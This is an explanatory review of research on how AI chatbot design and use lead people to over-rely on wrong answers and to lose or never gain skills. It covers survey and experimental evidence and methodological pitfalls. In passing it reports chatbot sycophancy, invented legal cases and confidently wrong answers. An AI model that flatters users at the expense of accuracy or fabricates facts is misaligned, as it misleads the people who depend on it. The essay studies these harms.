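# How the design and use of AI chatbots cause overreliance and loss of skill

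## What do overreliance and deskilling mean?

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are programs that reply to requests in ordinary language. Each runs on a large language model (LLM), which its developers trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. People use chatbots to look things up, write, program, study and get advice. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) cites estimates that more than a billion people use some form of generative AI. This spread has raised two concerns. People sometimes accept wrong answers they could have caught, and they sometimes do worse on their own after working with a chatbot.

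In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) use "overreliance" to mean either accepting an AI's output when it is wrong or handing over a task that the user would have done better to keep. One of their examples is a group of lawyers who filed a court brief citing six cases that an LLM had invented. A search of a case-law database would have shown that the cases did not exist. Deskilling is the decline of an ability that a person already had, through lack of practice. The same lawyers would be deskilled if they left all their research to a chatbot for years and could then no longer trace a line of precedent unaided.

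### Right and wrong answers, accepted and rejected

Suppose someone asks a chatbot 100 questions and it answers 80 correctly. The person accepts 90% of the correct answers and 90% of the wrong ones.

| | User accepts | User rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 72 (appropriate reliance) | 8 (underreliance) | 80 |
| AI wrong | 18 (overreliance) | 2 (appropriate reliance) | 20 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

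The user accepts 18 wrong answers and rejects 8 right ones. Rejecting right answers is called underreliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026) stress in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, that appropriate reliance means accepting right outputs and rejecting wrong ones, which takes some ability to tell them apart. The user in the table has no such ability, since they accept 90% of the answers in both rows.

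An acceptance rate alone is a poor measure of how well someone judges a chatbot's answers. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, and two users each reject ten. A user who rejects only wrong answers will still believe 10 wrong ones, while a user who rejects only correct answers will believe all 20, yet both have accepted 90%. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives a more extreme example, in which an AI is right two thirds of the time and people follow it two thirds of the time. Their joint accuracy can be anywhere from 33.3% to 100%, depending on which recommendations they override.

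Agreement with the AI doesn't prove reliance either, because the user may already have held the same view. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore counts overreliance only when a person answered correctly before seeing the advice, the advice was wrong, and the person switched to it. By this measure, the figure of 18 could be much lower. If the user would have got 12 of those questions wrong anyway, the user abandoned only 6 right answers because of the chatbot. The other 12 are still false beliefs, perhaps more firmly held now, but the user didn't give up a right answer to adopt them.

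The user in the table gets at most 74 right answers: the 72 accepted ones, plus 2 more if the user finds the right answer after rejecting the chatbot's wrong one. This user would have done better by accepting everything, which would have given 80, even though 18 of the 26 certain losses come from accepting wrong answers. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes the same contradiction in published experiments. People working with an AI often score below the AI alone, which looks like underreliance, yet most of the lost performance comes from wrong recommendations that people accepted, which looks like overreliance.

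They address this problem by measuring how often a person sides with the AI when the two disagree, then comparing that with what a perfectly rational person would do with the same information. Part of the shortfall comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. The rest, which they call discrimination loss, comes from following it on the wrong occasions. The user in the table mainly has the second problem, so a general warning to be more careful would do little to help. If the user became equally more wary in both rows, they would reject more right answers along with the wrong ones, so a test of any remedy has to report results for both.

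### Why accepting wrong answers can be reasonable

A tool that is usually right will sometimes mislead even a sensible user. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) simulates users who can solve a problem alone, accept the AI's answer without checking, or accept it only after checking. Each option has an expected score and requires some effort. In one worked case, the AI's answer is fully right with probability 0.8 (scoring 1), partly right with probability 0.1 (scoring ½) and wrong with probability 0.1 (scoring 0). If accepting without checking is the best choice once effort is counted, the user still loses an average of 0.1 × ½ + 0.1 × 1 = 0.15 points per question. The user's regret, the value lost compared with the best available choice, is zero.

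This argument depends mostly on how much effort checking takes. If the chatbot answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and a user working alone would get 60, accepting its answers gets the user 20 more right. Checking every answer might catch half of the chatbot's 20 errors and raise the score to 90, but the user would make 100 checks to correct ten answers. Few people would do that for a pub quiz, but for drug doses it would be worth the effort.

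Therefore, neither frequent use nor a high acceptance rate is evidence of overreliance. Better evidence would be that a person accepts answers just as readily where the chatbot is known to be weak, or where a mistake would be serious and checking takes a minute. Most experiments still use the outcome definition, which counts any wrong output a person accepts as overreliance, because it is easy to score. It measures how many false beliefs a person ends up with, but not whether it was unreasonable to accept them.

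Biswas's model leaves out loss of skill. Its simulated users learn how good the AI is, but their own ability stays the same however rarely they use it. Real people may get worse at what they stop doing, so a choice that is right for any single question could be a bad habit over a thousand of them.

### Trust is an attitude, reliance is an act

Researchers mostly distinguish between trust and reliance, which are used interchangeably in everyday speech. They follow a distinction that Biswas credits to Lee and See, in which trust is an attitude towards a system and reliance is the behaviour that may result from it. Either can occur without the other. Ibrahim and colleagues note that people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload. Someone with a deadline may paste in an answer they doubt, while someone who trusts a chatbot may still look everything up.

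A questionnaire about trust therefore cannot measure overreliance. Even a record of which answers people accepted is limited, because a user who considered an answer before accepting it looks the same in the data as one who accepted it without reading it. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* that outcome measures cannot separate "active rational reliance" from "passive blind compliance".

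### Losing a skill, never gaining it, and a brief dip

When people write a shopping list or store a phone number, they use an outside aid to reduce the mental work a task requires. Psychologists call this cognitive offloading. It is often worthwhile, since it saves time and frees effort for other things (Trattner, 2026, *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, citing work by Risko and Gilbert). But people no longer practise the work they offload, and the harm this does depends on whether they had the skill to begin with.

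People who use AI can lose a skill they already had, which is called deskilling, or fail to learn one because the AI does the work that would have taught it. Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024), in *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development*, treat the two separately. They describe an experienced radiologist who gets worse at telling similar abnormalities apart, and a trainee who never learns to do it well. They suspect that neither would notice. The radiologist still reads images all day with good results, and so doesn't feel out of practice, even though the software now does part of the work.

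Medical writers call failure to learn a skill "never-skilling". *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* lists it alongside deskilling and "mis-skilling", in which a person absorbs the AI's errors. Mis-skilling involves both overreliance and loss of skill, because the person accepts a wrong answer and then learns to do the job wrongly. It can happen at any stage of a career.

A drop in performance just after people lose access to an AI is distinct from both overreliance and deskilling. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people an AI assistant for 10 to 15 minutes, then took it away without warning. These participants went on to solve fewer problems than people who had worked alone throughout. The session was too short for them to have forgotten how to do fractions. They may have missed the practice that the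 others were getting or, as the experimenters suspect, come to expect instant answers and become less willing to persist. Either effect could fade by the next day or build up with daily use. Trattner cautions that such results do not by themselves establish a lasting loss of skill.

The same caution applies to encouraging results. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which people who had used an AI assistant did no worse once it was gone, and participants with less education did modestly better than those who had never had it. This is also a short-run result about unassisted performance, meaning how well people do a task after the AI has been taken away.

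Trattner proposes two measurements to keep these things apart. One compares people's scores with and without the tool straight after practice. The other compares groups who practised in different ways, testing them on new material without the tool after a delay of perhaps one or two weeks. The two can give very different results. Suppose people score 20 points lower when an AI is taken away straight after practice. On the later test, people who practised with the AI and people who practised without it both score 70%, while people who had no practice score 60%. The AI users then learned as much as those who practised without it, despite the 20-point drop. If the group that practised without the AI had scored 80% instead, the AI users would still have learned something, but less than they could have. Neither case is deskilling, because nobody has lost an ability they once had.

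### From control rooms to chatbots

Engineers and psychologists encountered overreliance and deskilling in cockpits and control rooms before chatbots existed. Automation bias is their standard term for the tendency to favour suggestions from an automated system and disregard contrary information, even when that information is correct. It produces errors of commission, where a person follows bad advice, and errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the system raised no alarm. In one experiment, every pilot who received a false automated alert to shut down an engine did so, though the same pilots said in interviews that they would never have shut an engine down on such an alert and would only have reduced its power to idle. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley classified the ways automation goes wrong, calling overreliance on it "misuse" and neglect of it "disuse".

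The classic statement of the skill problem is *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983). Bainbridge observed that designers automate a plant because they think the human operator is unreliable, then leave that operator to take over when the automation fails. Yet manual skills deteriorate without use, and people retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they retrieve it often. An experienced operator who has spent years watching a machine may therefore be out of practice when it breaks down, just when something unusual has happened and the operator needs to be more skilled than average. People also cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens, and they watch least carefully when a system has worked well for a long time.

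Bainbridge also saw the difference between deskilling and failure to learn, though she didn't use those terms. Former manual operators monitored the automated plants of the time, which were "riding on their skills". The next generation of monitors would not have learned those skills, because they would never have run a plant by hand.

Overreliance and deskilling call for different tests because they differ in what happens when the automation is removed. Macnamara and colleagues point out that automation bias disappears, since there is no longer any advice to follow. A lost skill stays lost until the person rebuilds it. Most of the research has come from psychology, medicine, education and human–computer interaction. Chalkidis and Søgaard searched the titles and abstracts of about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences for 2025 and found 10 on threats to cognition and mental health, and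 none on deskilling.

Unlike an autopilot, which does a bounded job, a chatbot will answer almost any question immediately and rarely refuses. Ibrahim and colleagues warn of an illusion of universal competence, in which users who see a tool excel at one task have little reason to suspect that it is poor at the next. This range also matters for skill, because a chatbot can take over writing, reasoning and judgment together, whereas a calculator displaces little besides mental arithmetic. Whether that loss of skill matters while the chatbot remains available is a separate question.

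Chatbots also differ from older automation in producing fluent language. Readers tend to take fluency and length as signs of accuracy, but an LLM produces both whether or not its facts are right. Its errors can therefore be hard to notice, which may be the most awkward difference from older machines. A chatbot describes an invented court case in the same confident prose as a real one, whereas an autopilot outside its normal limits will typically disengage and hand control back to the pilots. Bainbridge thought all automation "should fail obviously" and worried about controllers that hide a fault by compensating for it.

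### From a design feature to a harm

Explanations of either harm have the same three-part form:

design feature → what the user does or thinks → false belief or lost skill

The feature may belong to the model, such as a confident tone or sycophancy (agreeing with users or flattering them at the expense of accuracy), or to the interface around it, such as a box that shows sources. Users respond to the same feature differently. For example, one person reads the sources, while another feels reassured that they exist. Trattner stresses that a feature, the action a user takes with it and the user's sense of being in control are separate, and that changing the feature does not reveal which of the other two caused any effect.

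Answer-first delivery, in which a chatbot gives a complete answer before the user has attempted the problem or formed a judgment, can lead to both overreliance and loss of skill. For example, an office manager who has handled leases for years might now paste each one into a chatbot and ask by what date the firm must give notice. The chatbot immediately replies with a date and a paragraph of reasons. One day the date is wrong because an amendment on the last page made the deadline a month earlier. The manager glances at the main clause, sees that it matches the chatbot's answer, and stops reading. The manager therefore believes the wrong date, and the firm misses its deadline.

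The manager can also lose skill, even when the chatbot gets every date right. The manager used to search each lease, notice when an amendment overrode a clause, and work out the date. Now the chatbot does this, and after a year or two the manager may be slower at it and miss more. A new colleague who has only ever asked the chatbot may never learn how. A more accurate chatbot would therefore reduce missed deadlines but not the loss of practice. It could even make that loss worse, because people would less often discover an error that sends them back to the lease.

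## How do researchers establish what causes them?

A chatbot caused the office manager to miss a deadline if the manager would have found the right date without the chatbot, or with one that behaved differently. Researchers can't observe the same manager in both situations, so they compare groups of people. The reliability of the comparison depends on how closely the groups match.

### What surveys leave open

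The easiest method is to compare people who already differ in how they use or regard AI. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Respondents gave 936 usable examples of tasks they had done with it. For each example, they rated their confidence in the AI and in themselves from 1 to 5 and said whether they had thought critically. They said they had in 555 examples (59%).

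People who were more confident in the AI reported critical thinking less often. Each extra point of confidence was associated with about half the odds of critical thinking (a log-odds coefficient of −0.69). Someone with a 60% chance of thinking critically at one level of confidence would have about a 43% chance one point higher. Each extra point of confidence in one's own ability was associated with about 30% higher odds of critical thinking.

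Lee and colleagues state that their analysis "does not establish causation". Confidence in AI may well make people careless, but people can also stay confident because they never check its answers and so seldom learn when one is wrong. Easy tasks could make people both more confident and less careful. One respondent had asked ChatGPT to make a passage sound professional, knew it could do something so simple, and never thought about it. That may have been sensible, but the survey didn't measure each task's difficulty. It also had no comparison group, because everyone in it used AI.

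Gerlich (2025), in *AI Tools in Society*, compared AI use with critical-thinking scores among 666 people in the United Kingdom, whom he recruited through social media. Heavier users scored lower. How much lower is unclear, since Gerlich gives the correlation as −0.49 in one table and −0.68 in another. (A later *Correction* (Gerlich, 2025) replaced a different table and left the conclusions as they were.)

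The scores are also weaker evidence than they seem. In the printed questionnaire, respondents rate their own habits, such as how often they compare sources, and half of the eight critical-thinking questions are about information from AI tools. The question about frequency of use gives virtual assistants and recommendation algorithms as examples, so it isn't specifically about chatbots.

Here too, causation could run the other way, if people who dislike weighing up sources use AI to avoid it. Age could also explain the link, since respondents aged 17 to 25 both used AI more and scored lower. So could education, since more educated respondents used AI less and scored higher. Researchers can adjust statistically only for differences that the questionnaire measured. Gerlich calls for experiments that vary people's AI use and measure the effect.

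Self-reports can also mislead, because people misjudge what AI does for them. In a small trial described in Undark's *Are We Offloading Critical Thinking to Chatbots?* (2025), software developers predicted that AI tools would make them 24% faster, but they took 19% longer when they used them. *Training to Code with Generative AI* (2024) reports that LLMs increased how much students thought they had learned, even after controlling for how much they had actually learned. Lee and colleagues noticed that some respondents confused spending less effort on a task with spending less on critical thinking.

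### Random assignment, and what to vary

Suppose a coin toss decides which of 200 office managers get a chatbot. The two groups should then have a similar mix of careful and careless managers, and of keen and reluctant AI users. If one group misses more deadlines than chance would explain, the chatbot caused the difference.

But a chatbot combines speed, tone, explanations and complete answers, and this experiment compares that whole combination with whatever the other group had. Researchers often pay too little attention to what the other group had. In *ChatGPT in education*, Weidlich, Gašević and colleagues (2025) criticise research on learning with ChatGPT for loosely defined treatments and mismatched control groups, and conclude that nobody can yet confidently credit the reported gains to ChatGPT. *Color Me Confounded* (Lawson, Martella and colleagues, 2026) also critically analyses such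 comparisons. The criticism applies equally to reported losses. If one class gets a chatbot and the other gets extra attention from a teacher, the difference in their marks can't be attributed to the chatbot alone.

To find out which feature of a chatbot matters, experimenters vary one feature and hold the answer constant. Every manager might see the same wrong date, but half would see it introduced with "It's definitely" and the rest with "I think it's". Any difference in how many accept the date then comes from the wording. This is hard to do with a live chatbot, because it words each reply differently, and telling it to sound less certain may also change its answers. Experimenters can write the replies in advance, but then participants can't ask follow-up questions, which is how many people would catch a mistake. The feature can also be part of the interface. *Training to Code with Generative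 AI* finds that being able to copy and paste encouraged students to seek solutions, and that they learned less as a result.

Rare errors are hard to study. If a chatbot is right 95% of the time, a participant who asks 20 questions will see one error on average, and each participant will see a different one. Researchers therefore plant wrong answers, for example to questions about films, so that everyone sees the same errors. This measures how people respond to an error, but it doesn't measure how often they would encounter one in normal use. If participants accept 60% of planted errors and a real chatbot is wrong on 2% of similar questions, its users would come to believe about 1.2 wrong answers per 100 questions. Seeing many planted errors in one session may also make participants warier than they would be at home.

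Tests of unassisted performance compare people who have just lost an AI with people who never had one, and losing it is itself disruptive. In their second experiment, Liu and colleagues therefore gave the control group a sidebar of worked solutions they had already seen, and removed it when the other group lost the AI. As in any such test run online, the researchers could not prevent participants from using another chatbot and could only ask them not to.

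Conversation logs avoid this artificiality. Undark reports that Anthropic, which makes Claude, analysed a million conversations between Claude and university students. Because logs record what people typed, researchers can use them to check what people remember doing. Of the 37 people in Liu and colleagues' second experiment who said they hadn't used the AI, 31 had sent it no messages. But a log doesn't show what a student would have done without the chatbot, and it seldom shows what the student could do a week later.

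### Answer seekers and hint seekers

Random assignment protects a comparison only while the groups stay as they were assigned. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How Conditioning on Posttreatment Variables Can Ruin Your Experiment*, warn that researchers often undo this protection unwittingly by using something the treatment may have changed to split participants up, drop some of them, or make statistical adjustments.

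Researchers who study chatbots are especially tempted to split participants by type of use, because people use chatbots so differently. Liu and colleagues found that participants who asked the AI for answers did worse on a later test than those who asked for hints, but they caution that asking for answers didn't necessarily cause the lower scores.

Suppose 200 people practise fractions, 100 with a chatbot and 100 without. In each group, 50 are strong at fractions and 50 are weak. On a later test without AI, the strong people score 90 and the weak people score 50 however they practised, so the chatbot has no effect on anyone's score. But the weak people mostly ask it for answers, while the strong people mostly ask for hints.

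| Invented example | Strong (score 90) | Weak (score 50) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer seekers | 10 | 40 | 58 |
| Hint seekers | 40 | 10 | 82 |
| Whole chatbot group | 50 | 50 | 70 |
| Group without chatbot | 50 | 50 | 70 |

Only the comparison between the whole group that had the chatbot and the whole group that didn't gives the true effect, which is zero. Hint seekers scored 24 points higher than answer seekers, and answer seekers scored 12 points lower than the group with no chatbot. Both differences could be mistaken for evidence that asking for answers does damage, but they come entirely from who chose hints and who chose answers. The arithmetic would be the same if "weak" meant "in a hurry to finish".

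The real data show signs of this kind of sorting. People in the AI group who said they never used the AI later solved 89% of the test problems, against 77% in the control group. Neither set of people had help, so I would expect similar scores if they were alike. The most likely reason for the gap is that those who ignored the AI were unusually able or motivated. Liu and colleagues found similar scores across all these groups on a short test beforehand, which counts against a large initial difference in skill. But that test had only three easy problems, too few to tell a good student from a very good one, and it may have missed differences in motivation.

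Researchers can compare answers with hints more cleanly by randomly assigning people to a chatbot that gives full answers or one that gives only hints. Both groups then tend to have similar shares of weak and hurried users.

### Unequal exclusions and the use of a pretest

Dropping participants can cause the same problem. In the invented example of 200 people, the researcher might try to remove anyone who can't do basic fractions by dropping everyone who solved too few practice problems. In the group without a chatbot, 30 of the 50 weak participants are dropped. In the chatbot group nobody is dropped, because the chatbot solved the problems for them. The first group now averages about 79 and the second still averages 70, so the researcher reports a nine-point harm even though the chatbot had no effect on anyone's score.

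In their first experiment, Liu and colleagues excluded 6 of the 191 people in the AI group but 43 of the 163 controls, mainly through a rule about how many practice problems a participant had solved. The AI group later scored 17 percentage points lower. The researchers acknowledged that the uneven exclusions were a flaw, and in the second experiment they based the rule on a pretest taken before anyone had seen the AI. Exclusion rates were then similar, at 11.7% and 12.9%, and the gap shrank to 6 points. They had also changed other things, including the sidebar, so the exclusions may not account for all of the shrinkage, but the 6-point figure is still more trustworthy.

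Researchers can use a pretest to exclude the same sort of person from both groups, because the AI can't affect scores recorded before participants use it. They can also compare each person's later performance with their own starting point. A pretest doesn't prevent participants from quitting halfway through because the AI has been taken away, and it can't balance the groups on traits it doesn't measure.

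A pretest can also distort the results. A fractions pretest, for example, may remind people how to do fractions. Matthew Blackwell and colleagues, writing about experiments in politics, note that questions asked beforehand can prime people to see the treatment differently, sometimes for weeks, while questions asked afterwards risk the bias that Montgomery and colleagues describe.

### Lower effort or higher confidence?

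Even a sound experiment on a single feature doesn't show how the feature works. Confident wording, for example, might lead people to put in less effort, so they don't check the answer, or it might convince them that the answer is right, so they accept it even after looking at the source. Such an intermediate step is called a mediator. Ibrahim and colleagues list several candidates, including how likely people think the model is to be right, how likely they think they are to be right themselves, and what they stand to gain or lose. Identifying the mediator matters because a reminder to check might solve the problem if people are putting in too little effort, but do little if they are convinced that the answer is right.

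Researchers usually measure the mediator and calculate how much of the effect passes through it. Suppose, in another invented example, that confident wording raises acceptance of wrong answers from 40% to 60% and cuts the share of people who check from 60% to 40%. Among people who saw the same wording, those who didn't check accepted wrong answers 50 points more often than those who did. Multiplying the 20-point drop in checking by this 50-point difference gives 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10. The researcher concludes that 10 of the 20 points, half the effect, occurred because people checked less.

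A coin toss decided who saw the confident wording, so the wording caused the fall in checking. But participants chose for themselves whether to check, and those who did may have been people who knew the subject and would have rejected the wrong answer anyway. If making a typical person check lowers acceptance by only 10 points, the 20-point fall in checking explains 0.20 × 0.10, or 2 points, of the 20-point rise in acceptance. Participants' confidence was not randomised either, and people asked about it after accepting an answer may talk themselves into feeling sure.

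Experimenters can do better by randomly varying the wording and, separately, requiring a random half of the participants to open the source before answering. If the wording makes no difference among people who had to check, lower effort becomes the more plausible explanation. This isn't conclusive either, because telling people to check may suggest that the answer is doubtful, and so change their confidence as well as their effort.

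Gerlich has much less evidence for his claim that AI use weakens critical thinking through cognitive offloading. He splits the total association between AI use and critical thinking (−0.42) into −0.25 that runs through offloading and −0.17 that doesn't. The study randomised neither AI use nor offloading, and all three measures come from a single questionnaire. One of his tables puts the correlation between AI use and offloading at 0.89, so the two are hard to tell apart. The same correlations would also fit the reverse order, in which people who think less critically offload more and therefore use more AI.

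### From a paid session to a working day

Experiments that avoid all these errors can still mislead about ordinary life. Liu and colleagues paid participants in their first experiment $2.60 for about 13 minutes and told them that the payment didn't depend on getting the problems right, so typing "answer?" was a reasonable way to earn the money. People at work have more to lose. In the survey by Lee and colleagues, 116 of the 319 respondents said they thought critically partly to avoid bad consequences, including a pharmacist who risked suspension if her paperwork was wrong.

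Laboratory results might therefore exaggerate the harm, but work also brings pressures that a paid session lacks. Another 44 respondents said they had no time to think critically, including a sales representative who could lose their job for missing a daily quota. Higher stakes encourage critical thinking and tighter deadlines discourage it, and a survey can't show which effect is larger.

Short sessions can't show how people's habits change over months. A person may learn where a chatbot tends to fail, or may gradually stop checking for errors. Samples can also be unrepresentative. About 72% of Lee and colleagues' respondents were under 35, and nearly half of Gerlich's had doctorates.

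The use of superseded models weakens some findings more than others. Liu and colleagues used GPT-5 and, in their two experiments on fractions, supplied it with the solution to every problem in advance. A newer model would have given much the same answers, and participants who asked for them would have skipped much the same practice, so the model's age is little reason to discount those two results. Findings about how often chatbots err, or how confident or flattering they sound, go out of date much faster. Experimenters can avoid some of this problem by planting errors, because they then decide what the chatbot gets wrong. But they don't control what participants expect, and someone who hasn't noticed a chatbot error in months may read a planted one less warily than someone who caught one last week.

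## Why do people accept an answer because it is there?

Someone who can't remember what colour kit a football team wore in a film can guess, look it up or say "I don't know". Psychologists call the last option judgment suspension. The person learns nothing but avoids forming a false belief. When a chatbot has already supplied an answer, people can write that down, and they may stop asking themselves whether they know.

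Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments on this with 3,132 participants. Everyone faced the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose details that people rarely describe online, so that a language model would tend to invent them. Some participants had no AI. Others could consult Step 3.5 Flash, a model that got these questions wrong almost every time. In Study 1a it replied live. In the other studies, participants saw one of three replies that the researchers had recorded earlier. For example, the recorded replies gave Asenath, a character in *Joseph: King of Dreams*, a pet monkey, a falcon or a dove. (She has a cat.)

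| | "I don't know", no AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1a | 36% | 6% | not reported | not reported |
| Study 1b | 44% | 3% | not reported | not reported |
| Study 2, no money at stake | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2, money at stake | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3, no money at stake | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3, money at stake | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
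| Study 4 (advice shown unasked), no money at stake | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Study 4 (advice shown unasked), money at stake | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Access to the AI led people to give wrong answers to questions they would otherwise have declined or answered correctly. In Study 2, with no money at stake, people working alone declined 17% of the questions, got 28% right and got 55% wrong. With the AI available, they declined 1%, got 10% right and got 89% wrong. Of the 34 additional wrong answers per 100 questions, about 16 replaced an "I don't know" and the other 18 replaced right answers.

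People who could consult the AI were more confident than people working alone, but less accurate. On a scale from 0 to 100, people working alone rated their confidence at 29.6 on average, close to the 28% they got right. People who could consult the AI rated theirs at 75.9 and got 10% right. They would have scored about the same, 11%, by copying every reply, since 2 of the 18 recorded replies were acceptable under the researchers' marking key.

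Marcoccia and colleagues also put the questions to three stronger models, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which did better. All three failed on the hardest question, about a character's car, but they were often right on the others, and all three answered the one about the cat correctly. People who copied any of these models would have scored higher than the 28% that people scored alone.

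### Money and unrequested advice

In Studies 1a and 1b, a wrong answer carried no penalty, so participants had no reason to leave a blank even if they doubted the AI. In Studies 2 to 4, half the participants did have a reason, because they earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money by declining to answer.

The researchers predicted that money would make people readier to say "I don't know" and that having an AI would weaken this effect, but they found no sign of the weakening. In Study 3, which reminded participants of the payments at every question, money raised the share of "I don't know" answers by 9 points among people working alone and by 6 points among people with the AI. In Study 2, which mentioned the payments only once, any change in either group could have been chance. Money had a clearer effect on how people used the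 AI. In Study 2, people offered payments asked the AI for advice on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4, and got 17% right instead of 10%.

They would still have done better to decline all six questions, which would have lost them nothing. With 17% right and 81% wrong, a participant in that group would lose about 38 cents. But their average confidence was 73.5, and an answer with a 73.5% chance of being right would earn an average of 0.735 × 10 − 0.265 × 10 = 4.7 cents. Answering made sense given their mistaken belief that the answers were probably right, which helps explain why a financial penalty did so little to get people to say "I don't know" again.

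In Study 4, the AI's reply appeared beside every question whether or not participants wanted it, as AI summaries now do above search results. "I don't know" answers fell about as much as in Study 3, where people chose whether to ask the AI, so the effect doesn't depend on people choosing to consult it. Accuracy without a financial incentive was slightly lower than in Study 3 (7% against 11%), perhaps because even people who would never have asked saw the wrong answer. However, the two studies recruited participants separately, so this small difference may mean nothing.

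### Wrong answers that people could check

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) used problems that people can check for themselves, unlike the colour of a cartoon turtle, which nobody can work out by thinking harder. It adapted the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each problem has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

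Across three experiments, 1,372 participants each attempted seven such problems. Those with access to AI could open a chatbot (GPT-4o) beside each problem. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to about half of the problems, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the rest. It gave a short explanation with every answer.

In the first experiment, people without the chatbot got 46% of the problems right. Those with it got 71% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% right when its answer was wrong. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's output with minimal scrutiny.

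People who opened the chatbot and got a wrong answer went along with it 80% of the time. This overstates how many it misled, because many people would have given the same wrong answer anyway. The randomised comparison gives a better estimate. A chatbot that gave wrong answers lowered accuracy by 14 points, and people opened it on 53% of those problems. If the chatbot had an effect only when opened, then about 27 of every 100 wrong answers people asked for (14 ÷ 0.53) led them to miss a problem they would otherwise have got right.

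In the same experiment, people with access to the chatbot did slightly better overall than people without it, even though it was wrong half the time. They got about 51% of the problems right, compared with 46% for people without it. Their confidence rose from 65% to 77%, which was more than their accuracy rose, and it didn't fall noticeably among people who happened to receive more wrong answers.

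### Time pressure, incentives and individual differences

In their second experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some participants 30 seconds per problem. These participants opened the chatbot slightly less often than those without a timer (on 50% of problems, against 54%) and followed its wrong answers about as often (72% against 75%). The timer lowered accuracy by 13 or 14 points with or without the chatbot, partly because running out of time counted as a wrong answer. In an analysis of all three experiments together, however, time pressure shifted people towards following wrong advice rather than rejecting it and solving the problem. Some of that shift occurred because fewer of the people who rejected the advice then found the right answer.

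The third experiment paid some participants 20 cents for each right answer, plus entry in a $20 lottery, and told them after each problem whether they had been right. These participants rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the control group. They also followed its right answers slightly more often (92% compared with 88%), so they had become better at telling right advice from wrong, not just more wary.

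Wrong advice still did harm. Money and feedback raised accuracy from 42% to 64% on a problem without the chatbot, and from 31% to 46% on problems where the chatbot was wrong. Wrong advice therefore lowered accuracy by about 12 points in the control group and about 19 points among the people with money and feedback, who had more right answers to lose. Each person solved only one problem without the chatbot, so the difference between the two drops could be chance, but there is no sign that money and feedback reduced the harm.

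Some people were easier to mislead than others. Participants who reported more trust in AI followed more of its wrong answers, while those who scored higher on a two-minute reasoning test followed fewer. Across the three experiments, wrong advice also reduced accuracy less among people who enjoy effortful thinking. Ability probably protects people directly, because someone who can solve the problem may see that the chatbot's answer doesn't work. The result for trust is harder to interpret because participants filled in the trust questionnaire after the problems. Accepting the chatbot's answers without ever learning that some were wrong may have increased their trust in it.

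### Is it simply sensible to follow the advice?

People may accept an AI's answer because AI answers are usually right. Participants in the study by Marcoccia and colleagues may have followed the AI's advice for this reason even though it was usually wrong, because they didn't know it was wrong. Someone whose chatbot has been right about most facts has a reason to believe it about a turtle, and a confidence of 76 might be a fair estimate of how often chatbots get ordinary facts right. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that their design excludes this explanation, because following advice that was usually wrong couldn't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool. Shaw and Nave accept that surrender is "not inherently irrational" and may be the best policy when the other system is better at the task.

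A better test is to change the AI's record and see whether people respond. If they follow advice because it helps, they should follow it less once it stops helping. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four such experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI advisor, which argued for the answer the researchers had assigned it. In the first four conversations, the advisor was always right for some participants and always wrong for others. Some of the experiments also included an advisor that was right half the time. In the fifth conversation, the advisor always disagreed with the participant.

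The third experiment, with 420 students, is the most informative because it randomised both the advisor's record and whether participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. The fifth question was the one each participant had been most confident about, of the questions they had answered correctly. Their confidence in that answer averaged 95%. The table shows how many abandoned it after talking to the AI.

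| | AI had been right four times | AI had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Participants learned the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Participants did not learn them | 38% | 48% |

People who learned the correct answers responded strongly to the AI's record, as the rational view predicts. The others did not, and the difference between 38% and 48% could be due to chance.

That second result is less damning than it looks because the design gave those participants few ways to tell a good advisor from a bad one. Each advisor, right or wrong, agreed with them twice and disagreed with them twice, always on questions where they had felt sure, so only the quality of its arguments could have exposed the bad one. Some evidence suggests that people noticed the difference. In the early conversations without feedback, when the AI disagreed with them, it changed their minds 81% of the time if it was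 arguing for the truth and 48% of the time if it was arguing for a falsehood. Yet resisting individual falsehoods didn't make them any warier of the advisor by the fifth conversation.

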